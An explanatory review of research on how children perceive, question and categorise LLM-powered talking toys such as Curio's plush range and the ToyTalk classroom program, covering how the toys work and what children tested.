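# How children perceive and categorise conversational AI toys

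## What are conversational AI toys, and what does it mean to treat one as a social being?

Conversational AI toys are dolls, plush animals and small robots that hold open-ended spoken conversations with children. Their replies come from a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. The same technology runs chatbots for adults, such as ChatGPT, but the toy adds a character, a voice and a body that a child can carry. Researchers have begun to ask whether children think these toys can hear, think or feel, whether they treat them as friends, pets, playmates or teachers, and how that changes the way they play.

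Several of the toys in the research come from Curio, a small Silicon Valley company. Its plush range includes Grok (a rocket, unrelated to the xAI chatbot of that name), Grem and Gabbo. All three have the same conversational abilities but are advertised as different characters, according to *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026). Curio presents Grok as a fearless adventure partner, Grem as a warm-hearted, wise companion and Gabbo as a robot that sparks young children's creativity. Miko 3, a wheeled robot with a face on a screen, is for ages 5 to 10. Its maker markets it as a "companion" that helps children express feelings, according to *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma introduced itself as "your best AI friend" in tests for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, reported in *Trouble in Toyland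 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025).

Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In On the Impact of AI Toys*, gives an estimate of 22 million AI toys sold worldwide in 2025, though that category may include toys that don't converse. Nearly half of the parents in the survey behind Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) had bought an AI toy or considered it. Companies advertise these toys as companions, but only 22% of parents wanted that and 56% explicitly did not, according to Common Sense Media's risk assessment *AI Toys*.

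The market is also unsettled. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 campaigners counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. By early December Amazon had removed toys from eight brands, including Curio and Miko, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. Giella adds that California has passed a four-year moratorium on selling certain AI chatbot toys for children, starting in January 2027, and New York has passed a five-year one starting that February.

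### From a child's question to the toy's answer

In the study by Dangol and colleagues, a boy asked Grok when its birthday was. Grok answered August 28 and proposed throwing a mini rocket party. Nobody had to record that reply in advance. Producing a reply like this takes roughly six steps, and a child can notice some trace of most of them.

The first is the microphone. In Curio's toys it sits in a box inside the plush, and the child turns it on by shaking the toy or pressing a button. The toy replies when the child stops talking, so it may well talk over a four-year-old who pauses to think. Murray and colleagues tested toys from other makers. One had a button that the child holds down while speaking, and another waited for a wake word and went on recording for ten seconds after the speech ended. A third kept its microphone open and startled the testers by joining a nearby conversation.

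The system then converts the audio to text. Curio says it sends the encrypted audio over Wi-Fi to its servers, which process it before the LLM composes an answer. Speech recognition works poorly with young voices and unclear pronunciation. Miko 3's software sometimes transcribed "Hey Miko" as "CS GO", the name of a shooting game for players aged 17 and over, so when a tester asked the robot to dance, it explained how dancing works in that game.

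An LLM can sometimes correct a mishearing before the child notices it, though. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* (2025) describes a guessing game between a robot and Swedish preschoolers with language difficulties. When the clue was a striped animal, a child answered "tigel", which the speech recogniser transcribed as "dig". The LLM still correctly interpreted the answer as "tiger", presumably because it had the clue. The same can happen in a toy that uses an LLM to interpret transcribed speech, so a child may feel understood even when the speech recogniser has made a mistake.

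The third step, assembling the text that the LLM will continue, is the least visible and does the most to create the character. An LLM by itself keeps nothing from one exchange to the next, so the toy's software assembles a new text for every turn. *If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in ToyTalk, a classroom program in which children aged 7 to 9 designed a talking version of a toy they already owned. The child's choices about the toy's job, personality and rules go into the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any conversation. ToyTalk then adds the recent chat history, any relevant reference material and the child's new message. It does not send the photograph of the toy, so the model's only information about the toy's appearance is whatever someone has typed.

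A toy's persona is the name, character and manner that its makers or users instruct the model to keep up. Commercial toys let parents see some of this setup. Curio's app has a menu where parents can type requests, such as one for more talk about dinosaurs. *AI Teddy Bears*, a forum post by someone who bought a Witpaw-brand bear, describes an app with the chat history, stored facts and an editable system prompt, though the buyer's edits didn't affect the bear's replies.

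A toy's name and its friendships with other toys in the range probably come from the persona. Its favourite number might also come from there, or the model might make one up when asked and may give a different number next week. What the toy can recall depends on what the software stores and passes to the model. A tester told Miko 3 that his favourite colour was blue and immediately asked it what his favourite colour was. It replied that it did not know. In sessions that Dangol and colleagues ran, Grem once called a girl named Ivy "Nina", the name of another girl in her group. The software had probably stored the name but could not identify who was speaking.

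A model now generates the toy's replies. When a tester asked Miko 3 how it would feel if he left, the answer began "I would feel very sad if you went away". Like Grok's birthday, that sentence was generated because it is a likely continuation for a character meant to be a child's companion. The model would produce it whether or not anything in the machine resembled sadness, so a child can't tell from the sentence whether the toy feels anything.

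The toy also has a safety filter, which is either extra instructions to the model or a separate check on the words going in and out. The child notices the toy being evasive. Miko 3 often said that a grown-up could explain it better, and Grok usually said it wasn't sure and then changed the subject. The filter can also make the toy drop its character altogether. Spichak reports that when a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", the toy replied with a "friendly reminder" to keep interactions within the guidelines, which reads like a leaked moderation notice.

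Last, a synthetic voice reads the text aloud, adding pitch, pace and apparent mood. In the Swedish robot game, the model's text included a label for excitement that the robot did not speak. The whole process takes time, and testers at Common Sense Media encountered long lags, replies that froze mid-sentence and context that was lost within moments. When a toy is silent, a child must guess from very little evidence whether it is thinking, asleep, broken or ignoring them.

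### What Hello Barbie could not do

Internet-connected talking toys predate LLMs. Mattel released Hello Barbie in 2015. A child held down the doll's belt buckle to record, the doll sent the recording to company servers, and software there analysed the words and picked the most relevant line from a script. Xiao and colleagues report that the doll had more than 8,000 recorded lines. According to Murray and colleagues, it could also bring up a detail from a conversation weeks earlier, so this kind of recall predates LLMs too. Mattel withdrew the doll after a backlash over hacking and privacy.

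Writers scripted everything Hello Barbie could say, so they could decide her tastes and history once and keep them fixed. If a child asked something they had not foreseen, she gave the nearest available line. An LLM toy generates its answers, so it can respond to almost any question, including whether it is Spanish or likes to swim, which makes it far more rewarding to question. But Murray and colleagues found that the toys they tested did not always give the same answer to the same question, so a child has less reason to rely on what such a toy says about itself than a Hello Barbie owner had.

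### Four ways to treat a toy as social

People who report that children treat AI toys "as social beings" may have any of four things in mind.

- Talking to it politely. The child greets the toy, says please, and asks permission before asking a question. Researchers can count this in recordings.
- Saying it has a mind. The usual term is mental-state attribution: saying that the toy can perceive, feel, want, imagine or know. Researchers mostly measure it with interview questions.
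- Giving it a social role, that is, a familiar position in a relationship, such as friend, pet, younger child, teacher or parent. This shows in what the child calls the toy and in who gives the orders.
- Caring what happens to it. The child comforts the toy, or objects when someone hits it or shuts it in a cupboard.

Lena, an invented seven-year-old, has a talking plush rocket. She says "please" when she wants a joke and "thank you" afterwards. In her game, she is the mother and the rocket is the baby. When her father asks whether the rocket can feel sad, she says no, it's a computer. At bedtime she drops it head first into the toy box without another thought. A researcher who counted her good manners would report a very social relationship with the toy, while one who asked her about its feelings would report none. Both would be right about what they measured, and much of the apparent disagreement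 between studies may arise because they measure different things.

Saying that the toy has a mind is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. Adults do it too, with cars and printers. One well-known theory traces it to what people know about humans, their need to predict things and their wish for company.

Lena's baby game, by contrast, is pretence, which means acting as if something were so while knowing that it is not. A child who feeds a doll from an empty spoon knows the spoon is empty. With an ordinary doll, the child decides what the doll says and does, so nothing in the game can go against the child's wishes. An AI toy produces its own replies, which can contradict the game. When a child in a University of Cambridge study told Gabbo that it was time to go to sleep, the toy replied that it did not sleep, according to Spichak.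 Pretence also makes children's remarks harder to interpret, since "he's tired" could express a belief about the toy or be part of the game, and researchers disagree about how often such remarks are pretence.

### What children of different ages understand about minds

Children aged 3 to 5 already know a lot about other people's minds. Most three-year-olds understand that two people can want different things, and that someone who doesn't get what they want will be sad. They have more trouble understanding that someone can believe something false. In the standard test, a character puts a sweet in one place and leaves, someone moves it, and the child has to predict where the character will look on returning. Many three-year-olds point to where the sweet really is, while most five-year-olds point to where the character left it. Children this age are also good at pretending, and if an adult asks,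 they can usually say that the pretend tea isn't real.

Between the ages of 6 and 11, children get better at understanding beliefs about beliefs (she thinks that he doesn't know), white lies, sarcasm and hidden feelings. They can also explain their reasons, which is partly why researchers tend to prefer this age group for interview studies. These ages are averages, and many children develop these skills a year earlier or later.

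All of this concerns people, however. A four-year-old can know that Grandma may be wrong about where the sweets are without knowing whether a plush rocket can be wrong about anything. Common Sense Media asserts that children of 5 and under "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people" and recommends against AI toys at that age. The developmental findings do not support so strong a claim, because a child can think a toy has feelings and still know that it is a toy.

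### Why robots, smart speakers and chatbots are only indirect evidence

Very few researchers have observed children with toys of this kind. Dangol and colleagues worked with eight children aged 6 to 11 over two sessions. The Cambridge team observed 14 young children and their parents with Gabbo. The team also searched for earlier research on AI toys and early development and found seven studies, all from 2019 to 2022, before LLMs were widespread. Most of the evidence on children and talking machines therefore comes from other devices, which differ from toys in various ways.

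Smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa also talk and take turns in conversation, so findings about politeness, or about how children rephrase a failed request, should carry over fairly well to toys. But a speaker has no face and no character to cuddle, the whole household uses it, and people mostly ask it for music or facts. The older studies also looked at speakers whose replies were narrower and more predictable than an LLM's. Children can tell the devices apart, too. Two boys in the study by Dangol and colleagues complained that the toy didn't always listen, whereas Alexa "responds faster".

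Social robots, like conversational AI toys, have bodies, but many also turn their heads, gesture and follow a child with their eyes, which a plush rocket does not. If a child thinks such a robot has feelings, its movement may be responsible, so the result could overstate how a child would respond to a motionless toy. Robot studies may also understate that response, because a child owns the toy and can keep it for months, while a study robot typically goes back to the laboratory after a session or two.

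Chatbots on a screen can run on the same models as the toys, so the conversations are comparable, but there is no physical toy. ToyTalk comes about as close to one as a screen can. The 76 children whose work Xiao and colleagues analysed had each chosen a toy they already knew and could see its picture while they talked, by text or speech, but the replies came from a school computer. The study is therefore good evidence about the character children would like a toy to have, but weaker evidence about what they would think of their own toy if it answered them.

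## How do children find out who the toy is?

Dangol and colleagues observed eight children with the toys at the University of Washington. The children began by asking the toys about themselves. The researchers call this profiling, which means asking and testing who the toy is so as to place it in a familiar social category, such as friend or parent. The children also gave the toys orders, tickled them and set them sums.

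### Eight children and three plush toys

The study ran over two sessions in October 2025, with five boys and three girls aged 6 to 11. Half of them had used chatbots before. An 11-year-old boy said he didn't use AI, and a 7-year-old girl wasn't sure whether she did. The children played with three Curio toys, Grok, Grem and Gabbo. Curio sells its toys mostly for ages 3 and up, so the study didn't include the youngest children in its market.

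Each session lasted about an hour and a half, including 45 minutes with the toys. During those 45 minutes, children shared a toy in groups of two or three and also had to finish some comic strips about AI toys, so nobody played for very long. If the children got stuck, the adult researchers with them could suggest something to do, such as "Introduce yourself to one of the AI toys" or "Ask your AI toy a question". Children were free to ignore these prompts. The paper reports that children often introduced themselves, but it doesn't separate the questions that followed a prompt from the ones children thought of themselves, so some of those introductions may have been prompted.

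The researchers collected about 262 minutes of webcam video, the conversation logs from Curio's app, and the children's notes and drawings. Two researchers watched the videos and summarised every five minutes, with quotations. Each labelled the summaries independently, using codes such as "Conversation Breakdown". They compared codes with two colleagues, discussed disagreements, grouped the codes into themes and went back to the data for quotes to illustrate each theme.

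This is a reasonable way to discover what children do with a toy, but it can't show how common each behaviour is, because the researchers didn't count them. The paper's statement that children "frequently" asked about favourites is the researchers' impression of eight children.

These eight children were also unusual because they belonged to KidsTeam UW, a group that meets twice a week during the school year so that children and adults can design technology together. One of its standard methods is to have children write likes, dislikes and design ideas on sticky notes. Children with that much practice are probably quicker than most to question a new gadget and complain about it. They also knew the adults in the room well and may have been showing off to them a little.

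### From its name to its phone number

Nina asked Grem its name. Grem told her, said it was nice to meet her and asked for hers. She lifted the toy closer and said, "My name is Nina." Two children might meet this way, though Grem's question prompted Nina to give her name.

Joon asked Grok when its birthday was. Grok also mentioned celebrating with the other toys, so he asked when their birthdays were too.

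Elias decided the toy's gender without asking, saying, "I think this guy is a girl." The voice may have influenced him, since the toy's rocket shape gives few other clues to gender. Elias played with Grok for at least part of the study, and the musician Grimes voiced Grok when Curio launched it, according to Dazed's *Move over iPad babies*.

Joon also asked the toy whether it was Spanish, and it said it wasn't. When he then asked "English or Spanish?", it made a muddled offer to do with Spanish words, which didn't tell him what the toy was. Dangol and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to place the toy in a cultural category, but he may only have wanted to know which languages it spoke.

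The children most liked hearing about a toy's favourite things. When one toy said that its favourite number was seven, a lucky number, the three children in the group squealed, and Ivy hugged it and immediately asked for its favourite colour. Seven is a very common favourite among people, so it is an answer one would expect from a model trained on human writing.

The children also kept track of what they had learned about the toy. When Logan announced that they knew three things, Ivy corrected him, saying they knew four because "It doesn't know Taylor Swift." She counted a gap in the toy's knowledge as a fact about it, along with the things it had told them.

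Later Ivy asked Gabbo whether it had a phone number. Gabbo said no, it was "a play games kind of buddy". She brought this up again in the group discussion, disappointed, and an adult asked why a toy would need a phone number. "So it can talk to us whenever they want," she said. She may have wanted a friend who stays in touch, or she may have been suggesting a sensible feature that the toy lacked, since she spends two afternoons a week suggesting features.

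Children make up the details of an ordinary stuffed animal, such as its birthday, but they have to find out Grok's birthday from Grok. Jason Yip, a co-author who directs the design group, makes a similar point in UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026). He says children have always supplied the imagination that makes a toy move and talk, and now the toy comes with an "imitation of imagination".

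Curio has also given children details about the toys to discover. The toys often mention friends, who are other characters in Curio's range, so when Joon asked about the friends' birthdays, he was following up a hint that served the company's commercial interests.

Such questions alone are fairly weak evidence that children see the toy as a social being, though Dangol and colleagues interpret them that way. Pupils who used the text chatbot in *Ask Me Anything* (2025), some of them seventh-graders, asked for its favourite shoe brand and its shoe size, although they presumably knew it had no feet. In ToyTalk, where the toy was a picture on a school computer, Xiao and colleagues found that children tested identity most often. Children seem to ask personal questions of almost anything that answers, whether or not it is a plush toy, and some of them probably just want to see what it will say.

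The children's reactions to the answers are more informative. Hugging a machine for having a favourite number serves no practical purpose, and Joon had no practical use for the birthdays of toys he wasn't playing with. These reactions look like interest in a character, but we can't tell from them whether Ivy thought anything inside the toy actually preferred seven.

Name, birthday and favourite colour are questions for a first meeting, and two sessions are not much more than that. A child who has had Grok at home for three months may have stopped asking them, or may have noticed that its favourite number keeps changing. Dangol and colleagues acknowledge that children's view of the toy's role may shift as they get used to it.

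### Parent, troublemaker or pre-schooler

Some of the behaviour the paper describes as exploring the toy's role is ordinary politeness. Children said "Can I ask you something?" before asking a question, and added "please". The paper doesn't mention any particular reply from the toy. Earlier researchers found that children were also polite to voice assistants, so politeness is weak evidence of which role a child has in mind.

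Other children asked the toy to "get mad". Dangol and colleagues interpret this as inviting the toy to act like a parent, and they group it with the question "can I put you in timeout?" But the timeout question seems to reverse those roles. Parents give time-outs to children who misbehave, so a child who threatens the toy with one is acting as the parent and treating the toy as the misbehaving child. "Get mad" is also ambiguous. Siblings and friends get mad too, and a child might simply wonder whether a toy that is always cheerful can get mad.

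The toy turned down both ideas, saying it was there "to chat and have fun". This is probably because of Curio's instructions to the model, since a company selling to three-year-olds has good reason to stop its toys from getting angry with them. But this also rules out a lot of ordinary pretend play, such as playing house, where children need somebody to be cross and somebody to be naughty.

The toy was much more accommodating about school. Dangol and colleagues say that children treated it as a peer by giving it a school grade, and their main example is Elias telling it, "I'm in college and you're in pre-K." Pre-K is the year before kindergarten, for children of about four. Elias was 11 at most, so he was placing himself several years above his real grade and the toy below every child in the room. This is closer to treating it as a little brother than as an equal.

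The toy answered, "Let's have some fun in pre-K." Elias corrected it. At another point it called itself "the 2K kid", perhaps because the speech recogniser had misheard "pre-K". Elias explained that his school was 26 miles away and kept telling the toy to go to pre-K, but it kept offering him fun stories and games. A four-year-old would have protested, sulked, or joined in and stayed in the part. The toy accepted the role but showed no sign of recognising it as a demotion, so the game couldn't develop.

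In their discussion, Dangol and colleagues list peer, authority and companion as the categories into which children tried to fit the toys. The role-testing gives little evidence for authority beyond "get mad". GeekWire's *Kids go from curious to frustrated playing with AI stuffed toys* quotes two remarks from the university's video that suggest some of the children didn't want a toy doing a parent's job at all. Asked whether they would like an AI toy to read them a bedtime story, one child said it "just sounds awful", and another thought it would "destroy my dreams as a tiny kid". Both may have been joking, especially as they were on camera.

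### Can it feel, swim or draw?

Elias tickled the toy's toes and told the others, "they don't react when I tickle his toes." The toy overheard him, said that tickling didn't work on it, and praised his playful spirit. But in the discussion afterwards, Elias said he wished the toy would laugh, or "go like whatttt".

His expectation was understandable. Shaking a Curio toy switches it on, so a child already knows that it responds to at least one physical action. The toy had also just replied to a comment about tickling, which could easily suggest to a child that it had sensed the tickling itself, although it was responding only to the words.

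Ivy was at least partly joking when she asked Grem, "Do you like swimming in the dump?" Grem replied seriously that it couldn't swim, but that if it could, it would love to do so at a "cozy and beautiful beach". "You can't swim?" said Ivy, surprised. Her surprise is hard to interpret, since few eight-year-olds would expect to take a plush toy swimming. Perhaps she thought that a character who talked so readily about everything else would have a story about swimming too. Grem's answer was strange because it combined a true statement about the toy's body with a claim to like a particular kind of beach.

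Something similar happened when a child proposed noughts and crosses. Grem said that it could not draw, though the game sounded fun. Logan wrote "He cannot draw" on a sticky note, then said, "I wish it could draw. I want to see how it would draw." He switched from "he" to "it" within moments, so neither pronoun is good evidence of what he thinks the toy is. His wish also follows the format that the design group teaches. At home, a child might just have drawn for both players.

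Owen tested whether the toys could chat with each other. They talk about one another as friends, so he put Gabbo and Grok side by side. Each produced isolated lines unrelated to what the other had said, and the exchange soon broke down. An adult later said that the toys knew of each other's existence but couldn't hold a conversation.

Naming a friend in a toy's persona does not connect the two toys, so Grok probably processed Gabbo's voice as just another sound in a noisy room. Dangol and colleagues conclude that children want several toys to behave socially together, but one boy's experiment is limited evidence for such a general conclusion. It was still a good experiment, because Owen found a way to check what he had heard the toys say about their social life.

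All three toys came from one maker, and none could move. A wheeled robot such as Miko 3 might have done better on some of these tests, and a child might then have formed a different idea of what it was.

### Testing what it knows

Joon and Logan gave their toy increasingly hard arithmetic problems, starting with large multiplications and moving on to divisions with several steps. Eventually Joon asked for "5.2 sixtillion to the power of 5". The toy said it wasn't quite sure what he was asking, and Joon cheered. Admitting confusion was arguably the right response, as "sixtillion" isn't a number (he may have meant "sextillion"). But Joon was trying to beat the toy and counted its response as a win.

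Logan was uneasy about how much the toy could do. "It's weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12," he said later. The same knowledge isn't weird in a calculator or Alexa. When children play school with a stuffed animal, the child normally teaches and the animal is a pupil, but this one already knew the times tables.

Aayushi Dangol told UW News that the combination of a plush toy and signs of intelligence was "both interesting and disturbing for the kids". However, Logan is the only child quoted in the paper as saying something like this. A younger child who hasn't learned the times tables may not find the combination odd, or may be impressed by any answer that sounds confident.

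The paper also counts teasing as a test of intelligence. Elias told the toy, "I'm smarter than you." The toy agreed that he was really smart, and he called it "fake". He and Owen then asked whether it had chocolate on its face. It replied, "my favorite candy is you". When they laughed, it said that it was glad it could make them smile and that it was a rocket with a friendly face.

Dangol and colleagues conclude that the toy could answer factual questions but could not recognise humour or mockery. The boys may well have thought so too. But the toy's replies don't prove it, because a model instructed to stay positive would respond warmly to an insult whether or not it had recognised one. Current LLMs can usually recognise teasing in a written conversation. In a toy, they also get less information, since turning speech into text removes the sarcastic tone and giggling that a human listener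 would notice. A child can't see the instructions or the transcription, and only hears the toy thank him for making fun of it.

It is also unclear whether the boys were testing anything. Children tease each other because it's fun, and it's easy to carry on when the target never gets upset. Still, while the sums had shown them that the toy could do long multiplication, the teasing showed them that it didn't seem to recognise when somebody was laughing at it. The children then became considerably ruder.

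### What children asked Dino and Hello Barbie

In August 2016 another University of Washington team, which shared one member with the 2025 study, watched nine children aged 6 to 10 play with Hello Barbie and CogniToys Dino, a plastic dinosaur. Unlike the scripted Hello Barbie, Dino used IBM's Watson system to try to answer whatever a child said. The evidence is now historical, and because McReynolds, Hubbard and colleagues (2017), in *Toys that Listen*, were mainly interested in privacy, they recorded only some of what the children asked.

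Some of the questions would fit in the later study. A six-year-old boy asked Dino, "Can you fly?" Dino said, "Only if you throw me." Unlike Grem's answer about the beach, this joke doesn't imply that the toy has wishes. The children also liked asking Dino for jokes. A seven-year-old who loved sport wanted facts about his baseball team and got frustrated when Dino didn't have them. His mother explained that he was used to asking Siri, which could answer such questions.

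There is no mention of children asking about birthdays or favourite colours, though they may have asked, since the researchers were looking for other things. The older toys also gave children less opportunity to ask such questions. Hello Barbie led much of the conversation, opening with a list of questions, and children got annoyed when the doll wouldn't change the subject. McReynolds and colleagues found that children were most engaged when they could ask whatever they liked, which Dino allowed more than Hello Barbie did.

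All nine children noticed when a toy got stuck in a loop. They also worked out that Dino had stock phrases for questions it couldn't answer. After the study, the mother of one nine-year-old girl reported that her daughter had begun using these phrases with her father when she didn't want to do what he asked.

The team asked the children whether the toy could remember what they said and whether they would tell it a secret. Three said it remembered, and a fourth said it did but then deleted what it had heard. Two said no, and the rest were unsure or gave no clear answer. In the University of Washington's *Kids, parents alike worried about privacy with internet-connected toys* (2017), co-author Maya Cakmak called such toys "a social agent" to which people might disclose things they would not tell a computer or a phone. The children's answers were more guarded. Two would tell the toy a secret,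 three said maybe, and four said no.

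## What roles do children give a toy when they can choose its character?

In ToyTalk, a classroom program in which children design a talking version of their own toy, the largest group of children made the toy a helper. Children had no such choice with Grok, Grem and Gabbo, whose characters Curio set in advance.

Xiao and colleagues ran the study at a summer school for pupils from five public elementary schools in the southeastern United States, all in the federal programme for schools with many low-income pupils. The study covered the first two weeks, and three teachers led lessons of 30 to 60 minutes, depending on the school. The researchers could identify 71 of the toys chosen by the 76 children, who were aged 7 to 9: 33 stuffed animals, 11 vehicles, 10 media characters, 8 dolls and 9 other objects, including a tennis ball, a guitar and a dumpling.

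### How a child's choices reached the model

In the first week, the children used word banks (lists of suggested words) to fill in a worksheet about the toy's special job, its personality, how it talked, and what it could and couldn't do. They wrote a short story about the toy, then entered its profile into ToyTalk by answering questions such as "What is your toy's job or special purpose?"

ToyTalk added the child's answers to the system prompt in a fixed place. The program's administrative and safety instructions came first, then the child's profile, then instructions for the course, and towards the end a reminder of the persona. A child could make the toy shy or brave, but the safety instructions always came before anything the child wrote.

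The children could also set four sliders, for confidence, transparency, formality and assertiveness. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) covers the same summer school, along with older pupils who used a fuller version of the program. The software turned each slider position into a written instruction. At low confidence, the toy was instructed to hedge ("I'm not sure, but..."), and at high confidence, to state the answer flatly. Assertiveness controlled whether the toy gave way when a child disagreed with it. The children used the sliders in the third week. None of the 44 toys in that part of the data ended up with confidence set to low, and about two-thirds had it on high, although the default was medium.

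The software sent all these settings to the model with every message. Details a child told the toy in conversation were kept less reliably, because the model received only the 12 most recent messages in full, plus an LLM's running summary of the earlier ones. A detail from an earlier message, such as the toy's favourite colour, was lost if the summary left it out.

### Helpers, companions and a flying tennis ball

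Of 71 children, 29 (40.8%) gave the toy a helping or caring role, such as cleaning, picking things up, helping with homework or protecting people. Another 16 (22.5%) wanted a companion that would cheer them up, calm them down or spend time with them. Sixteen more (22.5%) wanted a partner for play or adventure that would race with them or make people laugh. Eight (11.3%) asked for powers no toy has. One wanted the tennis ball to fly, and another wanted Squidward, the octopus from *SpongeBob SquarePants*, to freeze time. The researchers couldn't classify the remaining two answers.

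I would not lean hard on the order of these categories.

The worksheet and the program both asked for the toy's job, and jobs are usually useful, so a seven-year-old who only wanted a friend had to describe friendship as a kind of work. The line between helper and companion is also thin, since a toy that protects people counts as a helper while one that calms them down counts as a companion.

None of the four categories has the child looking after the toy, which is odd because looking after dolls and stuffed animals is a large part of ordinary play. One child did want a baby doll that would "play, cry, and be cute", but in most of the designs that Xiao and colleagues describe, the toy does things for people. The question about a job may also have steered children away from toys that need care, since babies don't have jobs. Elias, by contrast, put Grok in pre-K without anyone suggesting it.

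Some designs stayed close to the toy's existing character, such as a guitar that would play music when someone was sad. Younger children may be stricter about a toy staying in character. In *Voice Design to Support Young Children's Agency in Child-Agent Interaction* (Hubbard, Ding and colleagues, 2021), 33 children aged 4 and 5 talked with their own stuffed animals at home. Each child sat the animal on a parent's phone, through which a researcher triggered spoken questions about something the child had made. The children could choose a "boy" or "girl" voice, both of which sounded like adults. One child said the voice should be turned off because the toy was a Pikachu, which only says "pika".

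When asked what the toy should sound like, these children suggested babies, other children, mothers and fathers, robots that beep, and characters such as Buzz Lightyear. Some wanted to swap roles with the toy, so that it told a story or answered their questions. The toy's software was scripted and asked nearly all the questions, so these findings are evidence about a talking stuffed animal but not about an LLM.

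### Kind, funny and not allowed to bully

Most of the ToyTalk children (48 of 71, 67.6%) wanted the toy to have a warm personality, using words such as kind, friendly, caring or happy. Twenty-nine (40.8%) wanted it to be funny or silly. Fewer wanted it to be brave or energetic (17), calm (16), or shy or careful (11). Most children combined types, as in "kind and brave" or "friendly and shy".

The children rarely asked for intelligence or knowledge. They might not have valued these traits in a toy, but they could also have taken them for granted in anything that runs on a computer, and they later tested them a great deal. The word banks also matter, because children given a list of personality words will mostly choose from it, and a teacher's list for seven-year-olds probably has more words like "kind" than like "knowledgeable".

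The rules were about manners and safety. Forty-one children (57.7%) said the toy must not swear, be mean, bully or otherwise be rude, and 27 (38.0%) said it must not hurt or upset people. A few said it shouldn't cheat, should tell the truth or should behave in class. The rules varied little between types of toy, such as trucks and teddy bears. They resemble classroom rules, perhaps because the children wrote them in a classroom. Still, a rule against bullying makes sense only for something that could bully, so the children were at least treating the talking version of the toy as a character whose behaviour needed rules.

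Older children in a looser setting made less well-behaved characters. In the study by Ozturk and colleagues, pupils aged 10 to 13 at a two-day camp built 34 chatbots about hobbies and designed ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One pupil's instructions included "Never admit you're wrong". These chatbots were not in toys, and the camp differed from the summer school in many ways, so age may not be the reason. A seven-year-old with a talking dinosaur at home and no teacher nearby might also want it to be naughty.

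### What the children checked

Once the toys could talk, 68 children sent them 2,539 messages. Xiao and colleagues classed 1,541 of these as probes, meaning messages that drew out, checked or challenged some property of the toy.

| What the child tested | Share of probes | Children who did so (of 68) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and persona | 33.2% | 61 | "What is your special job?" |
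| Knowledge | 32.2% | 60 | "What is the largest dinosaur?" |
| Capabilities and limits | 21.5% | 60 | "Can you eat fried worms?" |
| Memory | 9.1% | 36 | "What's my name?" |
| The relationship | 4.0% | 24 | "Do you like me?" |

The identity questions resemble those children use to profile ready-made toys, except that these children had written part of the answer themselves. Many asked about things they had not specified, such as whether the toy had a sister or what its life was like, which showed them what the model would add to the character they had created.

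The 4.0% for the relationship may understate how much children cared whether the toy liked them. The researchers excluded greetings and related social talk from the count because it didn't test anything, so a child who chatted to the toy for ten minutes might add nothing to this row. They also counted questions about the toy's best friend as identity. Some of the knowledge questions came from lessons on *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, the picture book the classes used in the second week, and these lowered the other categories' shares. A child may also need to ask "Do you like me?" only once, but can keep giving the toy new sums.

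About a third of the children (24 of 68) tested the relationship at least once, although the row's low percentage shows that such questions made up little of the testing in these lessons. One child asked whether the toy loved her, then whether it loved Katie, then Ava. The children were at school computers with classmates around them, and the toy was a photograph beside a chat window. A child alone in bed with a talking bear might ask such questions more often.

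### Isabella and Mia

One child typed, "my name is Isabella your name is Mia". The toy greeted Isabella and called itself Mia. The next day the child came back to the same conversation and asked, "what's your name". The toy answered, "Mia, your friendly story helper!"

The child already knew the answer, so the question tested whether the toy had retained the name. If Mia had come up only in the conversation, the model could have got the name only from the recent messages or the summary. If the name was also in the settings, the model received it every time, which made the test much easier to pass. The "story helper" part probably came from the settings, because the teachers had asked the children to give their toys a storytelling job that week.

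How a persona is supplied to a model can affect whether it lasts, as an experiment on a very different system shows. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) studied Paul, a personal assistant for adults that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. The assistant kept its persona in all 20 sessions when the software sent the persona instructions with every turn. When the software sent them only at the start and automated check-in messages followed, 37 of 40 sessions went wrong in some way, often with the assistant treating Paul as someone else. Even without the instructions, though, a rich conversation with a person could preserve the persona, at least for the next reply.

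Some assistants that had lost their instructions also chatted normally until Fraile Navarro asked, "who am I talking to right now?" Then all ten in one test identified themselves as Claude. The child's "what's your name" is almost the same question, and it can reveal a change that is hard to notice in friendly conversation.

Twenty-seven of the 68 ToyTalk children told the toy facts about itself in conversation, and at least 13 of them checked its memory within the next 20 turns. One child gave it several favourite colours, talked about other things and then asked what its favourite colour was. Another gradually named the toy Stitch Hawaii McCauley, asked for its "whole full name", and told it that it had a sister called Angel.

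In other tests, children changed one thing at a time. A child with a toy Lamborghini asked what would happen if something fell on it, and the car said it would get a tiny scratch. When the child moved the impact to the windscreen, the car said it might have trouble seeing the road. Another child's shark, which had a job at the Krusty Krab restaurant from *SpongeBob*, said it was at work. The child ordered a burger, got a joke about burgers instead, asked where the boss was, and then asked whether the shark was off work. Xiao and colleagues classify this as testing, and it could be, but it also looks a lot like playing restaurants.

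Nineteen children gave the toy a false premise. One asked where the caterpillar had found the two pears it ate on Wednesday, and the toy replied that the caterpillar ate them on Tuesday. After a rule about correcting mistaken questions was added to the child's settings, the child repeated the question with the same error. The toy corrected it again and added that the book doesn't say where the pears came from. The child then claimed that the caterpillar had eaten nachos. The child may have said Wednesday by mistake the first time, but the claim about nachos was surely meant to trick the toy.

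### When the toy stopped being the same toy

Xiao and colleagues found 58 episodes, involving 30 children, in which the toy's behaviour clashed with what the child expected. In 36 of them (62.1%), the toy broke continuity by forgetting something or contradicting its own identity. In 12, it misunderstood, refused or ignored what the child wanted. Seven were about facts, and three were about what the toy could do or was allowed to do.

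The researchers counted a clash only if the settings or the conversation showed what the child expected. This sensibly avoids guessing, but it favours continuity problems, because a name that a child has typed in is clearly recorded. The count would miss a child who expected a funnier joke but didn't say so.

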